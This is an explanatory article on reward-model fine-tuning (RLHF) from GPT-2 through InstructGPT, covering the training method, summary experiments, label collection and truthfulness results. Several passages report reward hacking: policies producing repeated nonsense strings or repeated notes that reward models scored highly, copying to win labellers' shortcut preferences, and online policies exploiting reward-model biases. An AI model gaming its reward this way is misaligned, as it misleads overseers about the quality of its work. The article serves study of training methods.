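# Reward-model fine-tuning from GPT-2 to GPT-3 scale: factual tasks and knowledge a model does not state

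## The question and the training method

Reward-model fine-tuning trains a language model on human judgements of its answers. People compare the language model's answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but can't write down a rule for one, such as continuing a story cheerfully or summarising a news article.

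In 2019 the AI company OpenAI tried the method on GPT-2, a language model it had released that year. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The model learned a style of writing from a few thousand comparisons, but on summaries it learned mostly to copy sentences from the source. A year later OpenAI published GPT-3, which is more than two hundred times larger than that version. This raised the question of whether the same training would work for a model of that size on harder tasks, where an answer has to be true as well as pleasing.

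### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are base models, which OpenAI trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2 in four sizes, trained on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and people usually use the name "GPT-3" for the largest. The architecture barely changed, so the differences between the two come mostly from GPT-3's larger size and much larger body of training text.

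| | GPT-2, 774M version | GPT-2, largest version | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 48 | 96 |
| Context length in tokens | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

(The GPT-2 paper gives the middle column's smaller neighbour 762 million parameters. OpenAI's code repository, *GPT-2*, notes that the paper's counts were wrong, which probably explains the mismatch.)

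Context length is the number of tokens a model can read and write in one pass. Instructions, examples, source text and answer must all fit within it. A token averages about 0.7 of a word, so GPT-3 could handle roughly 1,400 words at once and GPT-2 half that. Ziegler and colleagues stayed well within the limit by cutting every article at 500 tokens and allowing 75 for the summary. Newer models have much longer context lengths. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) lists 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 2 million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

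Coherence, meaning how far a text stays fluent, consistent and on topic, is harder to measure. OpenAI tried to measure it by asking around 80 Americans per model to tell news articles written by the model from ones written by journalists. The articles were about 200 words long. Readers were right 68% of the time with the 760-million-parameter GPT-3, which is close in size to the GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained against a reward. With the full GPT-3 they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the result was the same for articles of about 500 words. Readers' accuracy clearly fell overall as the models grew, although it was higher for the 760-million-parameter model than for the 350-million one. Over longer passages, GPT-3 still repeated itself, contradicted itself and included unrelated sentences.

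Text this fluent can still be false. Only 12% of judgements were correct for the article that fooled readers most, which was about a split in the United Methodist Church. According to the article, the denomination had split once before, in 1968, when about a tenth of it left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. In fact, the Evangelical United Brethren merged with the Methodist Church in 1968 to create the denomination.

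Researchers measure a model's store of facts with closed-book question answering, in which the model answers without access to any documents. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers, GPT-2 got 4.1% right, and its smallest version no more than 1%. GPT-3, with the same weights each time, got 14.6% with no solved examples in the prompt, 23.0% with one and 29.9% with a batch of them. The examples were about other questions, so they can hardly have supplied the missing facts, but they showed the model what sort of answer was wanted. Some of the gain surely came from better wording, since a correct answer in the wrong form can lose the mark, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* suggests that the style of the questions was unfamiliar to the model. Still, GPT-3 gave only about half as many right answers without examples as it did with a batch of them.

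A jump like that does not always reveal something the model already had. GPT-3 correctly removed stray punctuation from a word 8% of the time with no examples and 67% of the time with a hundred, which OpenAI's researchers took as a sign that the model was learning the task from the prompt. Facts are a better test than skills here, because a model cannot infer who wrote one book from being told who wrote another.

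### The training, step by step

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If x is a prompt, such as an article to summarise, and y is an answer, then ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model ρ produces y given x. Training changes a second model, the policy π, which starts as an exact copy of ρ, while ρ stays fixed as a reference.

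Training starts by sampling several answers to each prompt from the model. A labeller then picks the best one. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four answers at once, so that they read each prompt only once for all four. The researchers had first asked for marks out of ten, but two good labellers often used the scale differently, and marks drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the policy's changing output. Picking the best answer (a preference comparison) needs no scale, and in trials on artificial tasks it proved almost as informative as marks.

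The comparisons then train the reward model, r. This is another copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), in place of next-token probabilities. For a pair of answers, where the labeller preferred y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser), training minimises the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over all the comparisons. Here log is the natural logarithm and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The reward model in effect bets on the labeller's choice. If it scores both answers the same, it gives the winner a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. With the winner two points ahead the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; with the winner two points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong. For four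 answers, σ gives way to a fraction: e^r for the chosen answer, divided by the sum of e^r over all four. With only two answers the fraction reduces to the pairwise formula.

This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change it, so no value of r marks an answer as good enough or true. The loss also has no term for factual accuracy. The reward model estimates which answer a labeller would pick, so its scores track truth only as far as the labellers' choices do.

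Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights so that answers that scored better than expected become more likely and the rest less likely. PPO limits how far a single update can shift these probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled answers in this stage but at most 60,000 human labels, so for nearly all of its training the policy's only feedback came from the reward model.

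The score that PPO maximises also includes a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving its probabilities away from those of the model it started as. β sets the penalty's strength. If the policy becomes ten times as likely to produce some answer, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, so at β = 0.1, the value in the news-summary experiments, the answer loses 0.23 points. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled r so that scores for the original model's answers had a standard deviation of 1, which makes this penalty just under a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π, ρ), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances, so in some experiments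 the team fixed a target distance and let β rise or fall by up to 2% per step to hold it.

The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied. It also keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because its scores for very different text mean little. In the style experiments, labellers judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

It is possible to work out which policy would earn the highest average R. For each prompt it is

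π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Take each answer's original probability, multiply it by e^(r/β), and divide by the total, Z(x), so that the results add up to 1. The proof is short. Call this policy π_opt. Substituting it into the formula for R shows that any policy π earns, on average, β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π_opt). The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_opt.

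To illustrate the formula with an invented example, suppose a base model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 90%. If the reward model scores the correct answer one point higher, the ideal policy is right 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5, and almost always at β = 0.1. If the reward model instead scores the wrong answer one point higher, the ideal policy is almost never right at β = 0.1. An answer that the base model would never give keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward.

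In the ideal case, reward training only changes the probabilities of answers the base model could already give. That makes it a natural candidate for elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or ability it already has. The result then depends on which answers the reward model prefers. Actual training only approximates this ideal. PPO can stop well short of the optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues found in a test with a known reward, and an update prompted by one question also changes the model's answers to others.

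The reward model learns from the original model's answers, but the policy soon produces different ones. Labellers can keep judging the policy's current output while the reward model retrains on their choices (online collection), or they can do all their work in advance (offline). Online collection was hard to debug, and bad labelling often went unnoticed until a run was over. The researchers recommended a middle option, in which labellers judge a batch of samples, the policy trains with the reward model frozen, and the improved policy then generates the next batch for labelling.

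### Two kinds of accuracy

An answer has closed-domain accuracy if it says only what a supplied text supports. The 2019 summary experiments used this standard, and labellers had instructions to mark down summaries that included information missing from the source. An answer has open-domain accuracy if it is true of the world. GPT-2 made an open-domain error when it named California as the largest US state by land area, with a probability of 59%, and there was no supplied text to check the answer against.

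The two can point in opposite directions. A summary that faithfully repeats a newspaper's mistake is accurate in the closed-domain sense and false in the open-domain one; a summary that quietly corrects the mistake is the reverse. (The vocabulary is a trap, incidentally. Closed-book question answering measures open-domain accuracy, and "closed" refers only to the missing documents.)

The distinction matters for reward training because anyone with the source text and enough patience can check a summary, but checking a claim about the world takes knowledge or research. A labeller with neither can judge only how convincing the answer sounds, and the reward model will learn that judgement as readily as one based on accuracy.

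### How the question took shape in 2020 and 2021

OpenAI published GPT-3 without fine-tuning it, though *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* mentions fine-tuning as a promising direction. Early users had only the prompt, and they soon noticed that GPT-3 might be able to do a task and still not do it when asked. A base model continues text, so to get an answer the user has to find a prompt whose most natural continuation is that answer.

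Some AI researchers concluded in 2020 that the main bottleneck would become the mismatch between what users wanted and what the model was predicting. GPT-3 could fail at a task because it lacked the ability or because the prompt had called for something else. More parameters and data were steadily improving ability, but nobody had a comparable method for fixing the mismatch. Scale might even make it worse. Most documents that claim to explain how to build a cheap fusion reactor are nonsense, and a model that predicts such documents better will imitate that nonsense more accurately. Sceptics replied that this was an ordinary machine learning problem with a grander name, and that OpenAI could solve it by collecting good answers and training on them. That seems right where people can write good answers, but this approach helps less where the model may know more than the people writing them.

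Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2019 experiments, led a team at OpenAI whose job was to close this gap. Christiano's recruitment notice, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, describes the aim as a product that tries to help its user instead of predicting the next word of text from the internet. The team of seven had already fine-tuned GPT-3 against a learned reward. It was now spending 60% of its effort on tasks too hard for people to evaluate, chiefly summaries of texts longer than its trainers had time to read, with weaker models working on short passages to help oversee stronger ones. Another 20% went to applying basic methods to the commercial product, and the last 20% to experiments with human debate and conceptual work about subjects that nobody knew how to oversee. For those subjects, Christiano thought the biggest open problem was whether and how human overseers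 could use "knowledge" (Christiano's quotation marks) that the model had acquired in training.

One reader of the notice would happily have paid for the best possible text predictor, but not for one made worse by someone else's idea of helpfulness. Christiano answered that imitating someone trying to help is better than imitating someone writing an internet article, and that only a minority of uses called for pure prediction.

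In 2021 the discussion turned to a concrete case, health advice. GPT-3 had been trained on an enormous amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and some prompts drew sensible-looking advice from it. It could plausibly advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But when asked a plain question, it tended to answer like one of those strangers, since that is how such text usually continues. The question was how people who know less medicine than the model could get the best advice it is able to give, and how they could tell that they had. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, roughly limits the model to the standard of whoever wrote the examples. Reward training is easier for people, because recognising good advice is easier than writing it, but a labeller with no medical training may well prefer the answer that sounds reassuring.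 Some critics doubted that GPT-3 had any medical knowledge separable from the misinformation it had also learned.

The health case combines three questions that evidence can answer separately: whether the training works on larger models, whether it makes their answers true, and whether it brings out latent knowledge, meaning information encoded in a model that its ordinary answers do not show.

Preference comparisons can show whether the training works, in the sense that people prefer the trained policy's answers and the reward model predicts their choices. Because people can also prefer a persuasive error, researchers who want to know whether the answers are true need a check that doesn't depend on the labellers' taste, such as a source text, a known right answer or an expert. A policy can become more accurate by copying, saying less, declining to answer, or picking up new facts during fine-tuning,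 so greater accuracy alone isn't evidence of latent knowledge. To show that reward training brought out latent knowledge, an experimenter has to show that the base model already contained the information and that the training changed whether the model used it.

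## What the GPT-2 experiments found

Ziegler and colleagues tried reward training on two kinds of task. The style tasks, in which GPT-2 continued a passage of fiction in a particular manner, needed only 5,000 human choices. The main models for the summary tasks used 60,000.

### Continuing a story in a chosen style

The model received 32 to 64 tokens from a book and generated a 24-token continuation, about a sentence long. Labellers saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a separate experiment, the most vividly descriptive.

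The researchers first replaced the human labeller with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which always picked the continuation it scored as most positive. Because they knew the true reward, they could measure how much worse the policy did when it had to learn that reward from choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the difference was very small. The test also showed why the KL penalty matters. Without it, the policy wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier gave its output a 99.97% chance of being positive.

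Learning from human labellers took less data. Labellers preferred continuations from models tuned on 5,000 human choices to the untuned model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. These tests used 1,024 new excerpts, each decided by a majority vote of three labellers. Models trained on 20,000 choices won only 52% and 53% of the time against the ones trained on 5,000. The model tuned for happiness also beat a model trained on the review classifier 77% of the time, so a happy story evidently differs from a positive review. In one test passage, three characters walk up to a police station counter. The constable asks if he can help in the untuned model's continuation, while in the tuned model's he waves them in with twinkling eyes.

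The policy did not have to move far from the original model to do this. For the happiness task, the team held the KL divergence at 10, so the policy's continuations were typically about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the original model. Spread over 24 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token. The researchers suspected that style needed little data because language models can already learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. A story continuation can't be false, so these results don't measure accuracy.

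### Summaries

The summarization experiments used two datasets. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with short published summaries, and TL;DR (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") pairs Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. The main models learned from 60,000 four-way choices, without access to the human-written summaries. For comparison, the team trained a supervised model to imitate those summaries, and a combined model that had supervised training followed by reward training. They also included a baseline called lead-3, the first three sentences of the text.

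Labellers then compared the reward-trained model's summaries with the alternatives. The table gives the share of texts on which the reward-trained model won.

| Reward-trained model against | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Combined model | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences (lead-3) | 45% | 40% |

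A 774-million-parameter model beat people at summarising 96% of the time. That result is suspicious, especially since it also lost to a rule that needs no model. The explanation was in the summaries. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), counts how many sentences in each model's summaries appear word for word in the source. The researchers also read 30 summaries per model from each dataset and marked a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

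| | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| Combined model | 6% | 30% | 11/30 | 20/30 |
| Reward-trained model | 71% | 98% | 26/30 | 29/30 |

Thirty summaries is a small sample, and the researchers were uneasy about reporting their own judgements, which they did only for this result. But the gap between 8 and 26 is too wide to be due to chance. The reward-trained model was by far the most accurate because it copied from the source text.

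One Reddit post shows how this looked. Its author, a musician, loves the songs of Emma Blackery, has no idea why they are so moving, and is also jealous of her ability. The supervised model ran these together and had the author jealous of her music with "no clue why". The reward-trained model skipped an opening remark about YouTube and reproduced the next few sentences almost word for word. That is accurate, though hardly a summary. (The human-written summary was "Emma music gud yes very love magic", so the labellers who preferred the model to the humans may sometimes have had a point.)

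The model copied selectively. On CNN/Daily Mail, 78% of its summaries began with the article's first three words, but this fell to 1.4% for articles that opened with a tag such as "Winner:". On TL;DR, it almost never copied a greeting. Ziegler and colleagues called the models "smart copiers", but were cautious about how much of this selectivity to attribute to the reward model, because untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

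### Why the model copied

Labellers had instructions to penalise unsupported claims and, for news, inexact quotations, but none to penalise copying. Copying was therefore safer than paraphrasing, which could introduce mistakes. Untuned GPT-2 already copied a few sentences, and these were nearly always accurate. Labellers tended to choose them, so the reward model learned to score them highly, and the policy copied more without the purpose-built mechanism that some earlier summarisation researchers had designed. One would expect this from a method that mainly changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give.

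That account can't be complete, because it doesn't explain why the combined model copied much less. Before reward training, the combined model copied 16% of its sentences on news articles, twice as many as untuned GPT-2. After training it copied 30%, compared with 98% for the copying model. It should have gained by copying more, since labellers preferred the copying model to it on 74% of articles. A policy's starting point therefore seems to matter as well as what the reward favours. The KL penalty, which penalises each policy for moving away from its own starting point, may be part of the reason.

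The wish for accuracy also doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. They chose lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the source, over the human-written summaries 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% on CNN/Daily Mail. The researchers, however, found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They thought labellers wanted to work quickly and had used a shortcut, "if the summary copies, then select it". Labellers could check a copied sentence in seconds, but checking a paraphrase meant reading the source properly. They can't have looked only for copying, though. On news articles the model copied almost everything and still lost to lead-3, probably because journalists put the main points first.

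Agreement rates supported the same conclusion, though less clearly. With four options, random choices would agree 25% of the time. Two researchers agreed on about 61% of TL;DR comparisons, a researcher and a labeller on 38%, and two labellers on 46%. (These figures come from the detailed table in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% for researchers and labellers, apparently by mistake.) Labellers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which could well mean they shared a habit that the researchers lacked. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be chance, but the pattern was reversed on the happiness task, where no such shortcut was available. There, labellers agreed with each other 38% of the time and with researchers 44%.

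ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, ranked the models quite differently from the labellers. Among the models OpenAI trained, the combined model scored highest, and the copying model scored below even the supervised one. ROUGE doesn't measure truth either, and the supervised model had learned from far more than 60,000 examples. Still, the disagreement is a reason to read the outputs before trusting the labellers' verdict.

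The summary tasks also may not have needed 60,000 choices. On TL;DR, labellers preferred the model trained on 30,000 to the one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%. On CNN/Daily Mail, the model trained on only 15,000 won narrowly. The researchers attributed these reversals to noise, because separate training runs varied a lot and repeating them with human labellers was expensive. The smaller differences in their results may also be noise.

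### Collecting labels during training or in advance

For the main summary models the team collected labels online, on a schedule that set how many it needed before the nth of the two million sampled answers:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels at the start and N the number at the end. Under this formula, three quarters of the labels added after the start were due by the halfway point. If the labellers fell behind, training paused. The team retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, each time starting from the original GPT-2 and using all the labels collected so far.

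Online collection made no difference for style, but it did for summaries. Labellers preferred the online model's summaries to those of a model trained on 60,000 labels gathered in advance, by 64% to 36% on TL;DR and 65% to 35% on CNN/Daily Mail. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR, which doesn't match its results table.) The offline model's summaries were also often inaccurate. Online collection probably mattered more for summaries because the summary policy moved much further than the style policy from the text its reward model was trained on.

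However, online collection hurt label quality. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, typically had to return each judgement within about 30 minutes. It checked their work by mixing in questions with known answers, built from the original model's output. As the policy changed, its answers stopped resembling those in the test questions, so labellers could in principle tell when they were being checked. The offline experiments used the same rushed process because the team had expected online collection to be crucial. The comparison therefore shows the value of collecting labels on fresh answers, but it doesn't show how well either method would work with careful labels.

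A coding error one night showed another danger of running training unattended. It reversed the signs of the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy towards the continuations labellers liked least, while its English stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to reject sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time, and later suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run, like the cord workers can pull on a Toyota assembly line.

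These problems led OpenAI to plan on collecting labels in batches instead. More recent experiments suggest that batching loses little performance. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on pairs of better and worse answers. The starting model won 27% of comparisons on a chat benchmark. This rose to 53% with training on answers sampled in advance, 82% when the answers were refreshed every ten steps, and 83% when they were refreshed at every step. Mathematics problems showed the same pattern, even when the answers were refreshed only every hundred steps.

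*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared offline, batched and online labelling on a 9-billion-parameter model. Both batched and online labelling did much better than offline. The best method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline result with 200,000, but it also selected the pairs of answers whose outcome its reward model was least sure of, so the gain wasn't due to online collection alone. Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse, which the team prevented with a small change to the training signal.

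At least one study found the opposite. In *CroCo* (2026), which studied preference training across languages, offline training gained about 0.6 over its baseline, while online training stayed within 0.2 of it. *CroCo*'s explanation is that an online policy keeps finding and exploiting the biases of a fixed reward model. That may be right in this case, but Lanchantin and colleagues also used a fixed reward model in their chat experiments, where online training easily beat offline training.

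None of the three experiments had people labelling answers during training. Lanchantin and colleagues and *CroCo* generated new answers as training went on but did not update the judge, and Asghari and colleagues used a larger model to simulate labellers. Time pressure doesn't make a simulated labeller less reliable, so these results can't show how much it harms human judgement, which was OpenAI's main reason for changing its approach.

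### An outside attempt at music and poetry

OpenAI released its code with a small version of GPT-2, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern tried it on folk tunes written as text. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes about 23 rounds of training and rating between November 2019 and January 2020. Gwern judged 7,429 pairs of tunes by ear (counting each tie twice), which took more than 40 hours.

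The policy repeatedly collapsed after thousands of steps into one kind of output, usually a single note or phrase repeated to the end of the piece, which the reward model scored highly. Gwern rated those samples as bad and retrained, but the next run collapsed into a different repetition. With a stronger KL penalty, the policy still collapsed, but suddenly rather than gradually. In a final blind test, Gwern preferred the tuned model's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons (44%), which is close enough to half that the training may have made no difference.

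One practical problem was that the released code automatically scored any text −1 if it had no full stop in the expected place. Music notation rarely has full stops, so for a time nearly every tune got the same score. Gwern blamed the trouble mostly on too few ratings, but also on the choice of pairs. OpenAI's labellers compared continuations of the same passage, which isolates what makes one better, whereas Gwern compared unrelated tunes.

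Poetry went worse, and Gwern soon gave up on it. The poems were slow to judge, and each had different flaws, often in its meaning. Fixing them would have required knowledge of the world, and Gwern doubted that a reward model could learn this from comparisons alone.

### The small model and the poor labels

OpenAI concluded that data quality was the limiting factor in the summary experiments. The best evidence is the labellers' preference for lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of a text, since that preference does not depend on the size of any model. But in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their labellers much more closely, and those labellers also preferred lead-3 to the human-written news summaries. This time the researchers checked for themselves and generally agreed. So on CNN/Daily Mail, part of what looked like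 careless labelling was probably a fair judgement of weak summaries. On TL;DR, the new labellers rated simple copying poorly, which suggests that the 2019 labels were at fault, although Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered the Reddit posts and their summaries for quality.

Better labels would not have made GPT-2 good at paraphrase. The untuned and supervised models, which had learned from no human comparisons, wrote accurate summaries for 6 and 8 of 30 TL;DR posts, respectively. They swapped names and merged unrelated sentences. The supervised model's training may have encouraged some of these errors, since people summarising their own posts can mention things they never wrote in them. If labellers had rejected every copied sentence, they would have been choosing mostly among inaccurate summaries.

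Accurate paraphrases were rare, and reward training can in principle make a rare answer common. Here, the combined model kept paraphrasing after reward training, but its accurate summaries rose only from 8 to 11 on TL;DR and from 19 to 20 on CNN/Daily Mail. Perhaps the labellers did not reward accurate paraphrases consistently, or perhaps a reward model of GPT-2's size could not tell an accurate paraphrase from a plausible one. The researchers could not show that their reward model had learned anything more than to favour copying. Gwern's small reward model failed to recognise a note repeated to the end of a tune, even though its ratings came from one attentive person with no reason to rate carelessly, but it had far fewer ratings to learn from.

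To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same labels. Ziegler and colleagues reported human judgements for only one size, so we can't tell from their results how much a larger model would have helped.

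## The same training on larger, more coherent models

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used the same labels to train two models with GPT-3's design, one with 1.3 billion parameters and the other with 6.7 billion. The task was again to summarise Reddit posts. Each policy had a reward model of its own size.

### Summaries at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters

Along with model size, the training setup had changed since 2019. The policy now started from a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries, and the KL penalty held it close to that model instead of to the base model. The network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward no longer shared its weights with the policy, because its early updates could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining if the weights were shared.

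The team also worked much more closely with its labellers, giving them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room where they could question the researchers. Labellers compared two summaries at a time, and the dataset grew to 64,832 comparisons. They agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In 2019, labellers had agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with one another.

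Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter reward-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times as large, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward-trained model did better than both. These percentages are lower than the 96% that GPT-2 had scored by copying, but the new labellers were less inclined to favour copied sentences.

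The reward-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which can include more of the post. Length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size. Even after a correction for length, labellers preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

Labellers gave each summary separate ratings for how much of the post's important information it covered, whether the post supported its statements, and how easy it was to read. Reward training improved all three ratings, and coverage improved the most. The larger reward-trained model earned a perfect overall score on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the human-written summaries. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old asks for advice about a first date at the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions the date, the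 beach and that the writer is asking what to bring. The reward-trained model's summary adds that it is the writer's first date ever, that it is tomorrow, and that the couple will cycle there.

The summarization skill carried over to news articles, which neither the policy nor its reward model had seen in fine-tuning. The larger model's news summaries scored almost as well as those of an equally large model fine-tuned on news summaries, though they used about half as many tokens.

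Reinforcement learning for the larger model alone took about 320 GPU-days, and the labels took thousands of hours. Because of these demands, the team never tested whether spending the same effort on writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate would have worked as well. The sceptics' 2020 suggestion that collecting good answers would be enough therefore remains open.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI next applied the method to the full GPT-3 and to almost any task its customers asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

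About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, without labels. Most of the ranked prompts came from customers testing earlier versions. Nearly half were requests for a piece of writing, 12% were factual questions without a source text, and only 4% were requests for summaries.

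Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a labeler who ranks nine answers provides 36 comparisons while reading little more than a handful of pairs would require. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this. The team then used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of all three sizes, because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters was less stable and took much more compute.

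In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. GPT-3 did better with a prompt that included examples of good responses, chosen after two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best wording, but InstructGPT still won 71% of those comparisons. It also won 73% against a 175-billion-parameter model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, so training with the reward model improved the answers beyond what imitation had achieved. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

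Labellers preferred answers from even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This is good evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the small model knew more, because labellers can prefer an answer for doing what was asked. For example, when asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced several more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog.

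The training took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

#### Losses on public benchmarks

Reward training made the models worse at several standard tests. SQuADv2 asks questions about a supplied paragraph, some of which the paragraph can't answer, and DROP asks questions that need counting or arithmetic on a passage. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. The researchers repaired much of the damage by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. Where R is the usual reward with its KL penalty, the policy now maximised the average of

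R(x, y) + γ log π(z)

Here z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. The second term rewards the policy for continuing to predict such text well, and γ, which the team set to 27.8, controls how much that term counts. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models' scores with solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reward training alone | With pretraining mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
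| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

(The name "InstructGPT" normally refers to the version in the last column.)

Mixing in pretraining data restored less of the lost performance when the prompt contained no examples. On DROP, fine-tuning lowered the score from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing raised it only to 15.2. In tests on the smallest model, using a KL penalty a hundred times the usual strength instead did not restore the scores, and the policy lost much of its reward.

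Some of the loss may come from how the answers are phrased. SQuADv2 and DROP are scored by the words an answer shares with the expected one, so a helpful full sentence can score lower than a bare phrase. But the loss did not shrink with model size. On SQuADv2 with examples in the prompt, reward training alone lowered the two smaller models' scores by 10 or 11 points and the largest model's by 18.

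#### Truthfulness

Labellers checked the models' outputs on customers' closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text or answering questions about it. With all model sizes pooled, GPT-3 made up information that was not in the source 41% of the time, and InstructGPT did so 21% of the time.

The team measured open-domain accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Human raters found a small but significant improvement in answers that were both true and informative, except from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

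The team also scored the answers automatically, using models trained to judge truth and informativeness. The improvement was larger on these scores, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model was no longer an exception. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

| | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.7 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
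| Reward training alone | 52.4 | 57.4 | 75.2 |
| Reward training with pretraining mixed in | 28.5 | 46.4 | 68.9 |

The automatic judges may have been generous, since the human raters saw only a small improvement, but some of the differences are still meaningful. Reward training raised both the share of the largest model's answers that were true and the share that were also informative. Supervised fine-tuning raised the first from 28% to 52% but hardly changed the second, because the model had mostly learned to avoid saying anything false by saying little.

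Mixing pretraining into the fine-tuning lowered the truthfulness score at every model size, with the largest drop at 1.3 billion parameters. One possible reason is that predicting internet text well includes predicting its misconceptions. If so, the same pretraining that fixed the drop in reading-test scores would also have brought back some of those misconceptions.

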